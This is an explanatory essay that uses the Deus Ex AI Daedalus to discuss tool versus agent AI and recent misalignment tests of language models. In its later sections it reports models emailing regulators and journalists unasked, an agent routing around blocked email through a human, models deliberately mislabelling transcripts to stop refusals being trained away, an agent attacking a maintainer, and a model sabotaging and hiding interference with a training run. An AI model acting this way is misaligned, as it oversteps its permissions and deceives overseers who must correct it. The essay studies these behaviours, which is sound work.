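### From a label to an action

In ordinary software, the link between label and action is easy to find. A spam filter labels an email, and the mail program moves it to the junk folder because a programmer wrote that rule. Some of the game's other machines work this way. The patrol bot in Paris has a database of wanted faces and a gun, and it kills three people because of one bad match. Majestic 12's list of Paris dissidents leads to action more slowly because human agents carry out the smears and killings.

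The game explains only part of how Daedalus goes from tool to agent. LawZero, a nonprofit research group in Montreal, counts affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency. Daedalus has plenty of affordances. It can write emails, authorise helicopter flights and talk inside JC's head. But the released game gives no goal that these actions would serve, and it doesn't explain where Daedalus learned to plan. Freeing JC took a pilot, an armourer, a French underground group and some idea of what would persuade each of them. Daedalus's origin as a kernel made to collect data does little to explain how it could plan this.

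Fans suggest that Daedalus's makers told it to fight terrorists. That would give its actions a goal and explain its ability to plan, which would already have existed for use against the NSF.

### The argument over tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) based a safety proposal on the difference between calculating and acting. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, didn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and neglected the possibility that it could be a tool.

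Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. In his description, tools and agents both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data, and they differ only in the last step. If programmers can separate the calculation from carrying out the action, they can have the program summarise its results for the user instead of acting on them. Karnofsky thought nearly all modern software allowed this.

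Echelon IV sounds like a tool in Karnofsky's sense, except in how it gets data. Such a tool works with the data it already has. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and why, although Karnofsky allows it a few simple collecting actions that people have judged safe in advance. Daedalus existed to collect data, so it had access to the whole network from the start and needed no further permission to reach Jock's inbox or JC's infolink.

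Karnofsky's critics at the institute replied that most of the difficulty lies in "summarise for the user". To explain a plan well, a program has to predict what the reader will come to believe and choose its words accordingly, which is a lot like choosing actions. The reader may also be unable to check the plan. A chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of continuations, so people take its advice on trust. Plenty of software also acts without asking anyone, such as a car's stability control, which can brake a single wheel on its own.

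*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, adds an economic argument. If a human accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, improving the machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose a surveillance program takes one second to flag a message and an analyst takes a minute to review it. An infinitely fast program would speed up the process by less than 2%, but removing the analyst would make it 61 times as fast, so anyone with a competitor will be tempted to do that.

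Branwen also argues that agents will be better at the tool's own job, because a program that can choose what to examine next learns more from the same effort. For example, a surveillance program might message a suspect and watch who the suspect contacts. Since an agent can always decline to act, it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. That is a big assumption for a surveillance program, because it could hurt people while it is still learning.

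Branwen's argument is about what people will choose to build, and the "want" in his title is a figure of speech. The argument explains why Everett gave Daedalus the means to attack, since a program that could only watch was little use to him against Icarus, but not why Daedalus turned on Majestic 12. Karnofsky had considered people like Everett. He thought that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that security measures should be used to stop them.

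*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, suggests that a capable tool asked for the best plan to reach some goal would identify itself as its owner's most useful resource, and might recommend putting itself in charge. Daedalus never proposes its own upgrade in the dialogue, and Everett upgrades it for his own reasons.

### A predictor without goals

In June 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had nearly $30 million in funding and 15 researchers. Bengio's team published a formal safety argument for the system in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

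Its core is a Predictor, which estimates how probable a claim is given all the data it has. The developers want it to learn from statements with their context attached. Roughly, the training data should distinguish "UNATCO's file accuses Silhouette of murder" from "Silhouette commits murder". This would have helped Daedalus, since Majestic 12 had filled the record with attacks it staged and blamed on others. A predictor that separated the two kinds of statement could forecast what UNATCO would write about a group and separately estimate what the group had done.

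Training is also supposed to be "consequence-invariant", a term from *AI Safety* (2026), which means the Predictor shouldn't learn to prefer one answer because of what people will do after reading it. Otherwise, training could gradually produce a system that picks its answers to steer events.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with agendas make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to appear by accident. If he is right, the *Deus Ex Bible* has the least plausible account of Daedalus, because in it the program becomes self-aware by accident. But his argument depends on how training searches among the possible predictors, since even very rare ones are easy to reach if training leads towards them. In *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, one critic expects that design to run into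 the same alignment failures as agents.

Even a perfect Predictor wouldn't have prevented Everett's upgrade. The safety argument covers agency that arises inside the Predictor, and according to its abstract, people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* describes a cautious version of this, in which an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. Everett's upgrade was much cruder. Morpheus, the prototype in his locked room, is closer to what Bengio has in mind.

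### Models that report their users

The closest real behaviour to Daedalus's comes from tests of language models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in invented situations where the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave the model a command line and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

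In one test, the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company whose executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the regulator. A user asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and copied the news organisation ProPublica.

Anthropic then ran a classifier over 414 test transcripts to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, including but not limited to whistleblowing. It found 58 for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was only somewhat worse than the older models by this measure, though its actions were often more extreme.

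Other developers' models did the same. The programmer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test in which a model keeps a company's logs and comes across evidence of fraud. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) gives the results for a version with an email tool and an instruction to act boldly. The models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Four models contacted the government every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. Willison attributes the whole effect to the instruction.

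There is good evidence for his view. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a hackathon project, started from a version of SnitchBench without the email tool and removed odd features of the prompt, including a promise that nobody would monitor the model's outputs and a line telling it to decide for itself how to use its tools. In this less contrived setup, the model stopped reporting. The runs were short, so the project probably missed some cases, but its author concluded that snitching takes "extremely unlikely coincidences".

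Later in 2025, Anthropic tested seven models with Petri, a program that simulates the people and tools around a model and scores what the model does. Taking away the model's explicit freedom to act lowered the whistleblowing score most. With that change, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also fell when the company's leaders weren't complicit or the wrongdoing was less serious.

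In 2026, direct leaks were rare in at least one demanding test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models inside fictional AI companies that were about to publish a misleading safety result. The 13 models, run 20 times each, sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, and six models never did. The setup is too different from SnitchBench for the two rates to show a trend.

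That count leaves out the run most like *Deus Ex*. Claude Opus 4.5, working under the name Atlas, found its outgoing email blocked and an industry discussion channel closed to AI assistants. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher, listed the ways a human could get it out, and drafted an innocent-looking question for her to post. Daedalus also needed a human's help, relying on Jock to fly the helicopter. But Daedalus let people assume it was human, while Atlas's colleagues knew it was an AI. Atlas also warned Jenny about the risk to her job.

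The main difference from the story is that developers gave these models their tools and tasks on purpose. The models were already agents when each test began, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a tool can become one by itself. They do show how an agent can go from judging that people are criminals to acting against them, the step the game skips.

### When the label is the action

Lynch and colleagues also tested models whose only task was to classify transcripts. In each transcript, another AI had refused an order, and the model had to classify whether that AI had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always "non-compliant". Some of the refused orders involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved watching citizens or classifying them by their politics.

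The researchers varied what they told the model about how they would use its labels. In the standard version, "non-compliant" transcripts would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, "compliant" ones would serve as the bad examples. The table gives the share of 90 calls in which two of the models returned the wrong label.

| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
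|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts were the same in the standard and reversed versions, so the stated use of the label must have caused the difference. Some of the models' written reasoning also contains an acknowledgment that the AI refused, followed by an objection to training refusals away. Models from other companies had much lower error rates, between 1.1% and 14.4% in the standard version. But the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking.

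This is the best real-world argument against assuming that a classifier is harmless because it only produces labels. A system that understands what its labels are used for can act through its choice of labels. However, the models here were general-purpose language models, and a simple spam filter has no such understanding. Their behavior is also roughly the reverse of what Daedalus does in Everett's account. Daedalus labelled Majestic 12 accurately and then acted on the label, while these models chose inaccurate labels because of the effects those labels would have.

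### Pacotti's forecast

In an interview with Vice, Pacotti, the game's lead writer, doubted that anything like Daedalus would exist by 2052, when the game is set. He said that a "truly autonomous, self-motivated electronic intelligence" was as distant as it had been in 2000. He gave the interview in 2015 or 2016, since he mentions *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided*, released in August 2016, as a game Eidos was still planning.

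He was wrong about autonomy by decades. In 2026, companies routinely let AI agents write code and run experiments with little supervision. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

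It is harder to say whether any of these systems is self-motivated. In the security incidents, the models were recklessly pursuing a task that people had set. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better candidate. In 19 of 20 attempts at another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, it interfered with a training run it had been ordered to carry out, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. But the scenario included old messages in which Gemini had already objected to the work, so the researchers had written part of its motive.

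Pacotti's other prediction has proved more accurate. He expected AI to arrive in mundane forms while "subtly robbing us of decision-making power", and mentioned people who blame "the GPS" for a wrong turn. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was also a route planner. Branwen uses the same example to argue that drivers who follow directions without thinking become extensions of the software.

### Fiction as evidence

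In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, objected to starting discussions of AI from films and novels, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. A storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. Those details then stick in people's minds and pull their estimates towards the story, even if nobody believes it. The plot of *Deus Ex* needed a mysterious voice to help JC out of a cell, so it couldn't use the more realistic outcome, a surveillance program that its operators switched off after it filed an embarrassing report.

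A story can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is, but only if each of its steps could really happen. *Deus Ex* leaves out the step between the label and the rebellion. Contrived experiments have a similar weakness. *What can be learned from scary demos?* points out that a strange test can show that a model can misbehave, yet provide little evidence about ordinary use. But in an experiment a real system has to take every step, and other people can change the prompt and rerun the experiment.

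Fiction may also influence how AI systems behave. In the Petri tests, models sometimes tried to expose plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests they were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. An early version of Claude Opus 4 wrote as if it were inside a fictional scenario, following a made-up company's instructions to play down animal welfare. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment that had got into the training data without the text explaining that the setting was invented. Further training mostly fixed the problem, and Anthropic's checks suggested the transcripts hadn't affected the model's behaviour more widely.
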